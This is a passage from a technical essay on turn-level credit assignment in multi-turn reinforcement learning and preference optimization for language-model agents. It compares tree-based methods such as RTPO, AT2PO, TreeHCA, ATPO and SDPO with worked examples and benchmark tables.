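| B2 | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| B3 | 5 | −1 | +2 |
| B4 | 4 | −2 | +1 |

Whole-conversation credit makes even B4, the worst of the four replies, more likely, because A1 had already put the conversation in a good position.

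Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split whole-conversation credit into three parts. Let *Q*(*x*, *y*) be the continuation value of a reply, *V*(*x*) the average continuation value of the policy's replies to that history, and μ the average score of all conversations. Then

$$R-\mu = \underbrace{R-Q(x,y)}_{\text{luck in later turns}} + \underbrace{Q(x,y)-V(x)}_{\text{advantage of this turn}} + \underbrace{V(x)-\mu}_{\text{value of the history}}.$$

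If B4's true continuation value is 5 and *V*(*x*) is 6, its credit of +1 is the sum of −1 from luck, −1 from the reply and +3 from the history. Subtracting the sibling average removes the history's part.

Whole-conversation credit is still correct on average. The value of the history doesn't depend on which reply the policy gives, so its effect on the replies to that history cancels out over enough samples. In a small batch, this effect adds noise, especially when some histories are much more promising than others.

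Subtracting the sibling average doesn't remove the effect of luck in later turns. Suppose conversations either succeed or fail, one reply leads to success 60 per cent of the time, and each of its three siblings does 50 per cent of the time. With one continuation per reply, the better reply gets a negative advantage about 35 per cent of the time.

### What RTPO's theorem assumes

Reverse-turn policy optimization (RTPO) trains agents that reason and call tools over several turns. It first runs one complete attempt, used only to supply starting points, and saves the state before each turn. Starting at the last turn, it samples sibling turns from the saved state, continues each one to the end of the attempt, and updates the policy only on the tokens of those sibling turns. It then moves back one turn and repeats this with the updated policy.

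The theorem on turn-level credit says that the sibling average gives an unbiased estimate of a turn's advantage, up to a correction for the size of the group. It needs these conditions:

- All the siblings start from exactly the same state, including the state of any tools or files.
- The policy samples the siblings independently.
- The rewards have fixed upper and lower limits.
- The policy whose advantage is being estimated also writes the later turns.

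The last condition comes from RTPO's procedure and its definition of the advantage. When all four hold, a reply's expected estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* times its true advantage, because the average includes the reply's own score. In the table, B1 beats the average of its three siblings by 4, so its estimate is three-quarters of that, or 3. The factor is the same for every sibling, so it changes only the size of the step. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would break this exact relationship.

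An unbiased estimate still includes any bias the judge adds to the final score. The second condition also rules out sampling many replies and keeping the promising ones, unless the method corrects for the selection.

Under a separate theorem, RTPO converges to an optimal policy, but the assumptions are much stronger. There must be finitely many states and replies, training must visit every relevant combination of state and reply infinitely often, and the values must be stored in a table with a separate entry for each combination. A language model instead uses the same parameters for every turn, so training on turn 1 can also change its replies at turn 4. Li and colleagues present the result as an idealised case that motivates the method.

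They also tried to isolate the effect of the credit rule by testing Qwen3-8B, an open model that could call tools, on mathematics problems. To remove another of RTPO's advantages, they gave every method the full history while it generated its attempts. RTPO answered 79.1 per cent of the problems correctly on the first try, averaged over four test sets. Three other methods with turn-level or tree-based credit scored 78.2 (ARPO), 76.3 (SeeUPO) and 74.7 per cent (TreeGRPO).

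RTPO's lead over ARPO is weak evidence. RTPO solved two fewer problems than ARPO on one competition set of 30 and two more on another, so most of the lead comes from a third set with only 40 problems. The methods also branch in different places, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of credit assignment from the effect of sampling.

A second experiment kept RTPO's credit rule and changed the continuations. One version finished each attempt with the current policy, while the other reused continuations from the start of the round and corrected for their age. On three web-research benchmarks, the version with fresh continuations got 64 of 403 answers correct, compared with 44 for the version that reused them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the two were practically tied, with 254 correct out of 2,096 for fresh continuations and 261 for reused ones.

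### Trees where most turns have no siblings

Sampling siblings at every turn requires many replies, because each sibling has to continue to the end of the conversation. For a conversation with ten assistant turns, four siblings per turn would take 220 replies, compared with 40 for four independent conversations. Most methods therefore branch in only a few places and pass the final scores up the tree.

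Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT2PO*, do this for agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their tree starts with ten complete attempts. It then adds twelve branches in two rounds, at turns where the model was least certain of its own tokens, for a total of 22 attempts. The value of a turn is a weighted average of the values of the turns that follow it:

$$V_n=\sum_{c} w_c V_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{H_c}{\sum_{c'}H_{c'}}.$$

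Here *H*<sub>c</sub> is the entropy of turn *c*, measured as the average negative log-probability of its tokens. If one follow-up has value 1 and entropy 0.6, and the other has value 0 and entropy 0.2, their parent gets 0.75 instead of the plain average of 0.5. Because the weights favour uncertain turns, the parent's value is no longer a straightforward estimate of the continuation value.

Zong and colleagues compared several credit rules on Qwen3-4B. The scores are the percentage of exact answers across four sets of questions that need more than one search:

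| Credit given to a turn | How values pass up the tree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Its value | Entropy-weighted | 48.81 |
| Its value | Plain average of the next turns | 48.43 |
| Its value | Plain average of all final scores below it | 48.52 |
| Its value minus the value at the root | Entropy-weighted | 48.19 |
| Its value minus its parent's value | Entropy-weighted | 45.80 |

The entropy weights add only 0.4 points over a plain average. The three-point drop in the last row is more surprising. The parent's value is a weighted average over the siblings, so subtracting it gives nearly the same credit as subtracting the sibling average.

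The likely explanation is that many turns in this tree have no siblings. A turn without siblings has the same value as its parent, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that turn. RTPO avoids the problem by creating siblings for every turn it trains on. A fair test of the sibling average in a sparse tree would subtract the parent's value only for turns that have siblings.

*TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to choose where to branch. After each search turn, the method measures how much the turn changed the log-probability that the model gives to that answer. A drop suggests that the turn was a mistake. The method then returns to the history before that turn, draws several alternative turns, and finishes one of them, favouring those that make the correct answer more likely.

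This selection makes the history look more promising than it was, so TreeHCA weights each follow-up by the inverse of the score that favoured it:

$$w_c=\frac{1/\rho_c}{\sum_{c'}1/\rho_{c'}},\qquad \rho_c=\exp(\text{change in log-probability}).$$

Suppose the new branch has ρ = 2 and succeeds, with a value of +1, while the original has ρ = 0.5 and fails, with a value of −1. The normalized inverse weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the parent's value is −0.6 instead of the unweighted average of 0. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that inverse weighting corrects for a known selection rule. The actual tree also keeps the original turn, which the rule didn't select, so the correction is approximate.

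TreeHCA gives a shared turn the same advantage in every thread that passes through it. In the example tree, A1 is part of three threads. Whole-thread rewards could reinforce it in one and penalise it in another, whereas TreeHCA combines the results below A1 into one value and uses it in all three. A1 still enters the loss three times, so the repeated counting discussed earlier remains.

### How much comes from better sampling

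A tree changes which attempts the model learns from as well as how it credits them. Zong and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, again with Qwen3-4B on multi-search questions:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random branching, GRPO loss | 45.42 | – |
| Limits on policy change applied per turn instead of per token | 47.75 | 2.33 |
| Branching at uncertain turns | 48.33 | 0.58 |
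| Turn-level credit | 48.81 | 0.48 |

The credit rule contributes the least. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the complete method from its public code, it scored 47.62, which is 1.2 points below the published result. That gap is larger than the difference the credit rule made.

Their own experiment separates the two factors more clearly by crossing branching rules with credit rules. It used Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, one of the question sets:

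| Where the tree branches | Credit rule | Exact answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Where the correct answer became less likely | TreeHCA | 51.76 |
| At uncertain turns | TreeHCA | 51.17 |
| At uncertain turns | AT2PO | 50.78 |
| Where the correct answer became less likely | AT2PO | 49.60 |
| At random | TreeHCA | 49.02 |
| No branches | One reward for the whole attempt | 47.46 |

Replacing AT2PO's credit rule with TreeHCA's adds 2.16 points under TreeHCA's branching but only 0.39 under AT2PO's. This makes sense because TreeHCA's branching favours promising turns, and only TreeHCA's credit rule corrects for that. With TreeHCA's credit rule held fixed, its branching beats random branching by 2.74 points. But each result comes from a single training run, and three runs of the full method on HotpotQA had a standard deviation of 2.30 points, so the ranking could easily change with other random seeds.

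Better sampling can help without any turn-level credit. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PATR, which scores unfinished attempts at regular intervals, branches from the best and stops the worst. PATR uses these scores only to decide where the tree grows, then gives each attempt one reward for all its turns, as GRPO does.

Qwen3-4B solved 27.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after training with PATR, compared with 24.8 per cent with random branching and 22.2 per cent with GRPO. The choice of branching points can matter even more for a weak model. On FrozenLake, a simple grid game, a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time after training with PATR, 56.3 per cent with random branching and 66.5 per cent with GRPO. When a tree method beats GRPO,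 its whole lead may therefore come from sampling.

### Medical dialogue with a known answer

The results so far come from search, mathematics, software and a game, where a program can check the outcome. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies dialogue. The assistant starts with incomplete information about a medical case, asks a simulated patient questions, and picks an answer from a list, all within eight turns. The patient answers only from a fixed set of facts. The reward still depends on the final choice and the format, not on whether the assistant was clear or kind.

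ATPO expands the tree where the value of the conversation is uncertain. It uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the history. At each turn, the assistant writes four candidate replies, the patient responds to each, and the critic's predictions give each candidate an estimated value *Q̂*<sub>i</sub>. The uncertainty is

$$U(x)=\alpha\left|V(x)-\frac14\sum_i \hat Q_i\right|+(1-\alpha)\,\operatorname{Var}_i(\hat Q_i),$$

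where *V*(*x*) is the critic's prediction before the reply and α is 0.3. The first term is large when looking one turn ahead changes the prediction, and the second when the candidates differ a lot in value. ATPO rescales the variance before combining the two. If the result is above a threshold, all four branches continue. Otherwise the method usually keeps one at random.

For credit, ATPO uses the critic's prediction after the turn minus its prediction before it, plus any reward from the turn itself. Cao and colleagues chose this over the sibling average because a turn with only one branch would get zero credit. Their baseline TreePO does use the sibling average, on a full tree with two replies at every turn. On MedQA, one of three test sets, the percentages of correct answers were:

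| Model | GRPO | TreePO | ATPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |

TreePO beat GRPO in all nine combinations of model and test set, by 2.4 points on average. This is the best evidence from dialogue for the sibling average, although TreePO's tree also changed the sampling. ATPO beat TreePO in seven of the nine, by 1.1 points on average, but it changed both the branching and the credit rule.

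The comparison in this study that comes closest to testing credit alone uses no tree. Cao and colleagues trained two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with a critic, one estimating a value for every token and the other a single value for each turn. The turn-level version scored higher in only five of the nine combinations, and its average lead was about 0.4 points, so turn-level credit from a critic made little difference here without the tree.

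The trained assistant performed about as well when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the patient, so its skill doesn't depend on one simulator's style. However, both simulated patients answered from the same kind of fact list.

### Hard pairs and soft targets

Developers usually collect a batch of trees and use it for several policy updates before collecting more. The first update changes the policy, but ordinary policy-gradient training keeps using the original credit. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TreeOPSD, which instead sets a target for each turn.

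Let *s* be the average change in log-probability per token of a turn since the policy wrote it, and let *V* be the credit that reached the turn from the final scores below it. TreeOPSD computes

$$p=\sigma(s),\qquad q=\frac12+\frac{V}{\tau},\qquad \text{push}=\tau(q-p).$$

Before the first update, *s* is 0 and *p* is 1/2, so the push equals *V*, as in ordinary training. The push shrinks as *p* approaches the target *q*, is zero at *q*, and reverses if an update overshoots. With the default settings, τ is about 12.7, so a turn with a credit of 1 has a target of 0.58. It reaches that target when the geometric mean of its token probabilities has risen by about 37 per cent.

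Zou and colleagues compare this with learning from preference pairs. For two siblings with credits of +1 and −1, the first update makes the first more likely and the second less likely, as a preference pair would. After that, training on a hard pair keeps widening the margin, while TreeOPSD stops when each reply reaches its own target. The soft labels discussed earlier also have a stopping point, but they set only the difference between the replies, so both could become less likely.

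The methods also differ when both siblings have positive credits, such as 1.5 and 0.5. Centring subtracts the pair's average of 1, which leaves +0.5 and −0.5. The second reply then becomes less likely even though it led to a better result than most attempts. TreeOPSD makes both replies more likely because it keeps the shared part of the update that centring removes.

Zou and colleagues argue that a few siblings cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, so it may be right to make all of them more likely. The objection is that the part of the score siblings share mostly reflects the history. If both siblings did well because the earlier turns were good, other replies to that history would probably have done well too. The tree then gives no reason to prefer the two sampled replies over unsampled ones.

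They tested centring with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy was higher without centring. But this tree is sparse, so centring gives zero credit to every turn without siblings. As with AT2PO, the difference in accuracy may come more from ignoring those turns than from any benefit of the common update.

The test of the stopping rule is cleaner, because one baseline used the same method of growing trees and the same credits but kept the push constant. These are average scores for the same 4-billion-parameter model over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

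| Training | Multi-search questions | Longer research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.37 (0.19) | 12.18 (0.27) |
| Tree with constant credit | 43.40 (0.17) | 13.07 (0.37) |
| Tree with soft targets | 44.13 (0.16) | 15.45 (0.39) |

Adding the tree and turn-level credit to GRPO made almost no difference on the shorter questions and added 0.9 points on the longer tasks. Soft targets added another 0.7 points on the shorter questions and 2.4 on the longer tasks. These gains come from how the updates use the credit, since the sampling method and the credit rule stayed the same.

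The answers to all of these tasks can be checked against a reference. Zou and colleagues also didn't train a DPO model on the same trees, so their argument against hard pairs is purely mathematical.

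## What a shared history isolates about a single turn

Comparing sibling replies seems to isolate a single turn. This could mean the training loss acts only on the turn where the siblings differ, or that the preference label measures how much that turn contributed to the conversation. For DPO, the claim about the loss follows from the formula, but the claim about the label needs further conditions, and most ranked trees don't meet all of them.

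### How the shared messages cancel

Suppose a developer runs DPO on two whole threads, one ending in B1 and the other in B2, and counts every assistant reply in both. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the history U1, and *x*<sub>2</sub> the history U1, A1, U2. With *s*<sub>θ</sub> again standing for the shift in a reply's log-probability, the quantity inside σ is

$$\beta\big[s_\theta(x_1,\text{A1})+s_\theta(x_2,\text{B1})\big]-\beta\big[s_\theta(x_1,\text{A1})+s_\theta(x_2,\text{B2})\big]=\beta\big[s_\theta(x_2,\text{B1})-s_\theta(x_2,\text{B2})\big].$$

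A1 follows the same message in both threads, so its shift appears on both sides and cancels. This holds for any model parameters, so the gradient of the A1 terms is also zero. Any number of shared earlier replies would cancel in the same way. The normalizing constant also cancels, as in the derivation of DPO, because both last replies have the same history. Running DPO on two threads that differ only in their last reply is therefore the same as running it on the last replies alone.

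The argument also works inside a reply. If B1 and B2 open with the same sentence, that sentence cancels, and the loss depends only on tokens from the first difference onward. Identical words after that point don't cancel, because they follow different text.

Training code can break the cancellation if it trims long conversations from the start to fit a length limit, because the longer reply may then lose part of the history that the shorter one keeps. SFT has no cancellation, so training on the B1 thread also trains the model to give A1 unless the developer masks A1.

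### Replies with different histories

B1 follows A1, while C1 follows A2. Let *x*<sub>3</sub> be C1's history. If an annotator compared the two replies by their rewards, the difference under DPO's assumptions would be

$$\beta\big[s(x_2,\text{B1})-s(x_3,\text{C1})\big]+\beta\big[\log Z(x_2)-\log Z(x_3)\big].$$

The second bracket doesn't cancel. The term β log *Z*(*x*) lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference model's replies to *x*, so it is large when the history makes a good reply easy. Treat B1 and C1 as final replies and suppose they have these values:

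| Reply | Reward | β log *Z* of its history | Ideal value of β*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| C1 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The ideal policy makes B1 more likely than the reference model does and C1 less likely. But C1 has the higher reward, so annotators would prefer it 73 per cent of the time. DPO without the *Z* terms would fit a difference of +1 in favour of C1 instead of the correct −2, because it would credit C1 with the good position that A2 had created.

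Pairing the whole threads doesn't help, because A1 and A2 differ and stay in the loss along with B1 and C1. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it compares conversations with different histories, as Li and colleagues showed by splitting whole-conversation credit.

### Effects on other turns

The loss for B1 over B2 has no term for A1, but training on it can still change A1's probability, because the model uses the same parameters at every turn. After a small training step of size η, the log-probability of any other reply *y*′ to a history *x*′ changes by about

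$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{B1}\mid x_2)-\nabla\log\pi(\text{B2}\mid x_2)\big],$$

where *m* is the current value inside σ. The change is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular. If B1 is more cautious than B2, for example, the model may well become more cautious at U1 too.

The loss also does not constrain the other turns. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a family of losses that includes DPO, many different policies can have the same loss, and some of them give high probability to actions that never appear in the data.

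*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a possible side effect of this kind. Its models were trained to give some instructions priority over others and tested on 80 two-turn conversations. The original Llama-3.1-Instruct scored 1.04 points lower on the second turn than on the first. The drop was 1.45 after SFT, 1.48 after DPO and up to 1.78 after the paper's own versions of DPO. The paper suggests that DPO's contrast trains the model to stick to its first answer. But SFT, which uses no rejected replies, widened the drop almost as much as ordinary DPO, so the contrast can't be the whole explanation.

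### What a rank measures

An annotator who ranks A1 above A2 may be judging the replies themselves or predicting where they will lead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. In the partial return model, people add up the rewards within each stretch. In the regret model, they judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For a single reply, the regret is

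$$\text{regret}(x,y)=V^*(x)-Q^*(x,y)=-A^*(x,y).$$

*Q*\* is the expected total reward from the reply onward if every later reply is the best possible, and *V*\* is the *Q*\* of the best reply to that history. *A*\* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best reply and negative for the rest. The advantages in the previous section were instead relative to the current policy's average.

Suppose an agent loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. It loses two points whether it takes two steps towards the goal or two steps away, so both are equally good under the partial return model, but the steps towards the goal are better under the regret model. The models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high return, but it is still a poor decision under the regret model.

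Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return gave it about 54 per cent, so neither model predicts single choices well. The results of the van's moves were also predictable, unlike the results of a reply to a human user.

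Sibling replies share the same *V*\*(*x*), so their difference in regret is a difference in *Q*\*, the value of each reply assuming perfect play afterwards. Under partial return, the label depends only on each reply's own reward. The loss and the trained scores are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from the training run which interpretation is right.

The interpretation affects how developers should use the scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that chatbot developers usually treat the score as a reward and train each reply as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if people judge only immediate reward, but it is correct if they judge regret, because the score then already accounts for the future and the best-scoring reply at each turn is the best choice overall.

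Adding up such scores across turns is riskier. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the total may arbitrarily favour longer or shorter conversations. The 2023 paper shows a similar effect in small grid worlds. In 75 runs, adding up the scores performed differently from taking the best-scoring action at each step. Checking whether an agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of those runs.

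Hejna and colleagues build the regret model directly into training. With the same penalty as DPO for moving away from a reference model, the optimal policy satisfies *A*\*(*x*, *y*) = β*s*(*x*, *y*), so the policy's own log-probabilities can stand in for advantages. For two stretches of behaviour, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t s_\theta(x_t^w,y_t^w)-\beta\sum_t\gamma^t s_\theta(x_t^l,y_t^l)\Big)\Big].$$

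DPO is the special case where each stretch is one reply and both replies have the same history. The general loss has no *Z* even when the histories differ, because an advantage leaves out the value of the history.

This changes which of B1 and C1 is preferred. If an annotator compares total rewards, C1 wins and DPO trains the model toward the worse decision. B1 wins if the annotator judges each reply as a decision in its own situation, and the same formula then trains the model correctly. Comparisons across histories are therefore possible in principle, but ranked trees don't contain labels of this kind, and it is unclear how reliably people could give them.

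Contrastive preference learning worked well when its labels came from regret. With sparse comparisons, it beat earlier methods on five of six simulated robot tasks. With human labels, results were mixed. On one of four datasets it scored 48.3, while the best alternative scored 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled this dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging regret. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

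An annotator can also be wrong about the future. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge the reward so far plus what they believe will follow. Suppose an annotator ranks A1 above A2 because they mistakenly believe that users hate clarifying questions. The regret model treats this ranking as evidence that A1 actually leads to better conversations. The paper proves that comparisons between all kinds of partial trajectories can separate people's goals from their beliefs. Sibling ranks alone can't separate the two, because they always compare the sum of each reply's reward and the annotator's forecast.

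Instructions to annotators can remove some of the ambiguity. OpenAssistant's guidelines prioritize accuracy and helpfulness, which suggests judging the reply on its own quality. A collector who wants annotators to judge continuation value should ask for it and, ideally, show them how the conversation continued.

### Conditions for a causal claim

The claim that choosing A2 over A1 would improve the conversation concerns the difference

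$$Q^{\pi,u}(x,\text{A2})-Q^{\pi,u}(x,\text{A1}),$$

where π is the policy that writes the later assistant replies and *u* is the user. Estimating it from a tree takes the identical histories, independent siblings and shared policy that RTPO's theorem requires. There are also some further conditions:

- Hidden parts of the history, such as private reasoning, have to match too.
- The same kind of user has to continue both conversations for the same number of turns. Long and colleagues give siblings equal rollout budgets for this reason.
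- Each reply needs enough rollouts to average over what users might say.
- The conclusion applies only to that history, because A2 might be the worse reply if the user had already explained the request.

Averaging over users takes more rollouts than most methods use. If two replies succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, ranking them correctly 95 per cent of the time takes about 130 rollouts of each. A human who sees only the replies has no rollouts to average, so their ranking is at best a forecast of the difference.

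Even a perfect estimate applies to whole replies, not to any one feature. If A2 asks a question and is also half as long as A1, the comparison can't show whether the question or the shorter length helped. To find out, a developer would have to sample several replies that ask a question and several that answer directly, all of similar length.

### When two turns share the credit

Suppose U1 is ambiguous. The assistant can answer immediately or ask what the user means, and its next reply can use what the user says or ignore it. These are made-up scores for the whole conversation:

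| First reply | Next reply ignores what the user says | Next reply uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 5 | 5 |
| Asks a question | 2 | 9 |

Asking the user a question lowers the score by 3 points if the next reply doesn't use the answer and raises it by 4 if it does, so the question has no fixed value.

Asking and then using the answer scores 4 points more than answering immediately and ignoring the user. We can divide those points between the two replies in several ways. If we change the first reply before the next one, asking gets −3 and using the answer gets +7. In the opposite order, asking gets +4 and using the answer gets 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, averages the two orders and gives 0.5 to asking and 3.5 to using the answer. All three divisions add up to 4, and we can't choose between them from the scores alone.

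A sibling comparison decides between asking and answering immediately by fixing how the conversation continues. If the policy uses the reply to its question with probability *p*, asking is worth 2 + 7*p*, which beats answering immediately when *p* is above 43 per cent. A model below that threshold gets labels that discourage asking, and training on them removes the conversations in which it could learn to use the replies. RTPO partly avoids this problem by training the last turn first, so earlier turns get their credit from better continuations.

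In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested labels that account for the next exchange. They simulated several users who asked the same factual question but wanted different answers, for example because "football" can mean different sports. Each user answered the model's clarifying question, and a model then gave a final answer. A reply's label depended on how many users got the answer they wanted, with ties going to the reply that answered immediately.

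These labels improved F1, a measure of how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted, by 4 to 5 per cent on three base models compared with labels that judged the first reply alone. One separately trained model gave the final answer after every clarifying question, so differences between systems that asked questions came from the questions. The result still depends on that model, because the same questions would be less useful with a model that handled the user's answers badly.

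### Histories made of preferred replies

When annotators continue only from the reply they prefer, every later comparison follows a history of preferred replies. B1 over B2 is still a fair comparison, since both follow A1. But without the branch under A2, the example tree contains no comparison after a lower-ranked reply, so a model can't learn from it how to recover from one.

A history can still contain a bad reply if all the options were bad, but this is rare. Suppose annotators see two samples per turn and always pick the better one. A reply from the worst tenth of the model's output enters the history only when both samples are that bad, which happens one time in a hundred. In ordinary use, where the model samples one reply per turn, such a reply appears one time in ten. After four turns, about 34 per cent of ordinary conversations contain one, compared with 4 per cent of the training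 histories.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences can identify the optimal policy, but the proof assumes that every possible pair of segments appears in the data. Continuing conversations only from preferred replies excludes most of those pairs. Hejna and colleagues reduce the weight of the rejected side in their loss, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data. That may prevent strange replies after a mistake, but it doesn't add examples of good replies.

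The segment method of Ma and colleagues has a similar gap. It replays a conversation from just before the agent's mistake, so the preferred segment shows how to avoid the mistake, not how to repair it. The losing segment continues past the mistake, but the loss lowers the probability of every reply in it, including any good attempt at a repair. Continuing some conversations from randomly chosen lower-ranked replies, and ranking the replies that follow, would provide better recovery data. C1 over C2 is a comparison of this kind.

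### Single turns, segments and whole conversations

Ma and colleagues compared their method, SDPO, with several baselines that share parts of its data. The SDPO and DPO pairs match a conversation that went badly with the best of five replays from the mistake onward. ETO and DMPO keep the bad conversations but pair them with new ones sampled from the start. The scores average ratings for reaching the agent's goal and for the relationship, with three different conversation partners:

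| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | What the two sides share | Replies in the loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert conversations, the starting point | – | – | 5.16 |
| More SFT on the better replays | – | Preferred side only | 5.17 |
| DPO | History before the mistake | One per side | 5.34 |
| DMPO | Scenario only | All, with discounting | 5.43 |
| ETO | Scenario only | All, equally weighted | 5.45 |
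| SDPO | History before the mistake | A segment of equal length on each side | 5.63 |

DPO and SDPO give the cleanest comparison because they use the same pairs and differ in how many turns the loss covers. A further test on these pairs applied the loss to every turn after the mistake. When two copies of the agent talked to each other, this scored 8.19 for reaching the goal, between the earlier results for single turns and three-turn segments. ETO's preferred conversations scored higher than SDPO's replays but produced a weaker model. Ma and colleagues suggest that starting the conversation from scratch also lets the partner behave differently, which can raise the score even if the agent does no better.

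DPO, the loss that isolates one turn, did worst of the four preference methods. This may be because its labels came from the rest of the conversation and favoured the replay. If the original and the five replays were equally good on average, the best replay would still beat the original 83 per cent of the time. The true figure would be even higher because the originals were all conversations with low scores. DPO attributes the whole result to the first differing reply, although luck, the partner and the agent's later replies also affected it. SDPO also trains on some of those later replies, which helps if they contributed to the success.

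SDPO gives up the exact cancellation in return. After the first differing reply, the two segments in a pair have different histories, so SDPO relies on equal segment lengths to remove the normalizing constant. Training collapsed when the losing segment was longer than the winning one. Ma and colleagues attribute the trouble with unequal lengths to the leftover constant. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that extra losing text lets the model lower the loss easily, by making its usual replies less likely in general. The pairs are also uncertain, since three of the researchers checked only 40 by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of the mistaken turn correct in 68 per cent, ambiguous in 27 per cent and wrong in 5 per cent.

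The replays also show why sibling replies should come from similar sources. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred side, its conversations scored higher than the agent's own, but the trained agent scored only 8.11 on its goal instead of 8.42. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4-turbo's replies were too unlikely under the agent's policy.

Single-turn pairs did much better for household robots in simulation. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, took attempts in which an agent broke a safety rule and rewound each one to the responsible step. GPT-4o gave the agent a hint, the agent chose a safer action, and the researchers removed the hint before training. In one task, the agent had to put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe choice was to wipe the plate first. They then compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on whole attempts, using the same model and the same amount of data. This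 table gives the tasks that the agent completed safely:

| Training | Main test, of 32 tasks | Extra object in the scene | Unfamiliar target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 0 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| DPO on whole attempts that both finish the task | 0 | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| SFT on the safe actions | 7 | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| DPO on pairs with the same history | 9 | 35.5% | 46.9% |

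Whole-attempt pairs still did poorly when both attempts had to finish the task, so failed attempts weren't the only problem. However, SFT on the safe actions alone came within two tasks of the same-history pairs on the main test. The experiment is therefore good evidence against pairing whole attempts here, but weak evidence that contrasting the two actions adds much to imitating the safe one. Lee and colleagues also used the 32 test tasks to choose which version of each model to report. The agent trained on same-history pairs finished 19 of those tasks, safely or not, compared with 21 for the untrained agent.

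The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks do. A single action often determines whether a household task is safe, so a pair that differs only in that action contains most of what the agent needs to learn. A negotiation depends on several replies that work together, such as the clarifying question and the reply that uses its answer.

A shared history isn't enough to make turn-level pairs useful. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) compares methods on 500 simulated conversations about recommendations. Training on whole conversations helped a little, while training on turn-level pairs from simulated trees made the agent worse. The tree methods sampled 2,500 conversations and the whole-conversation methods 1,000, so a smaller sample doesn't explain the failure. The paper attributes it to noise, which is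 plausible because each turn's label depended on only a few simulated continuations.
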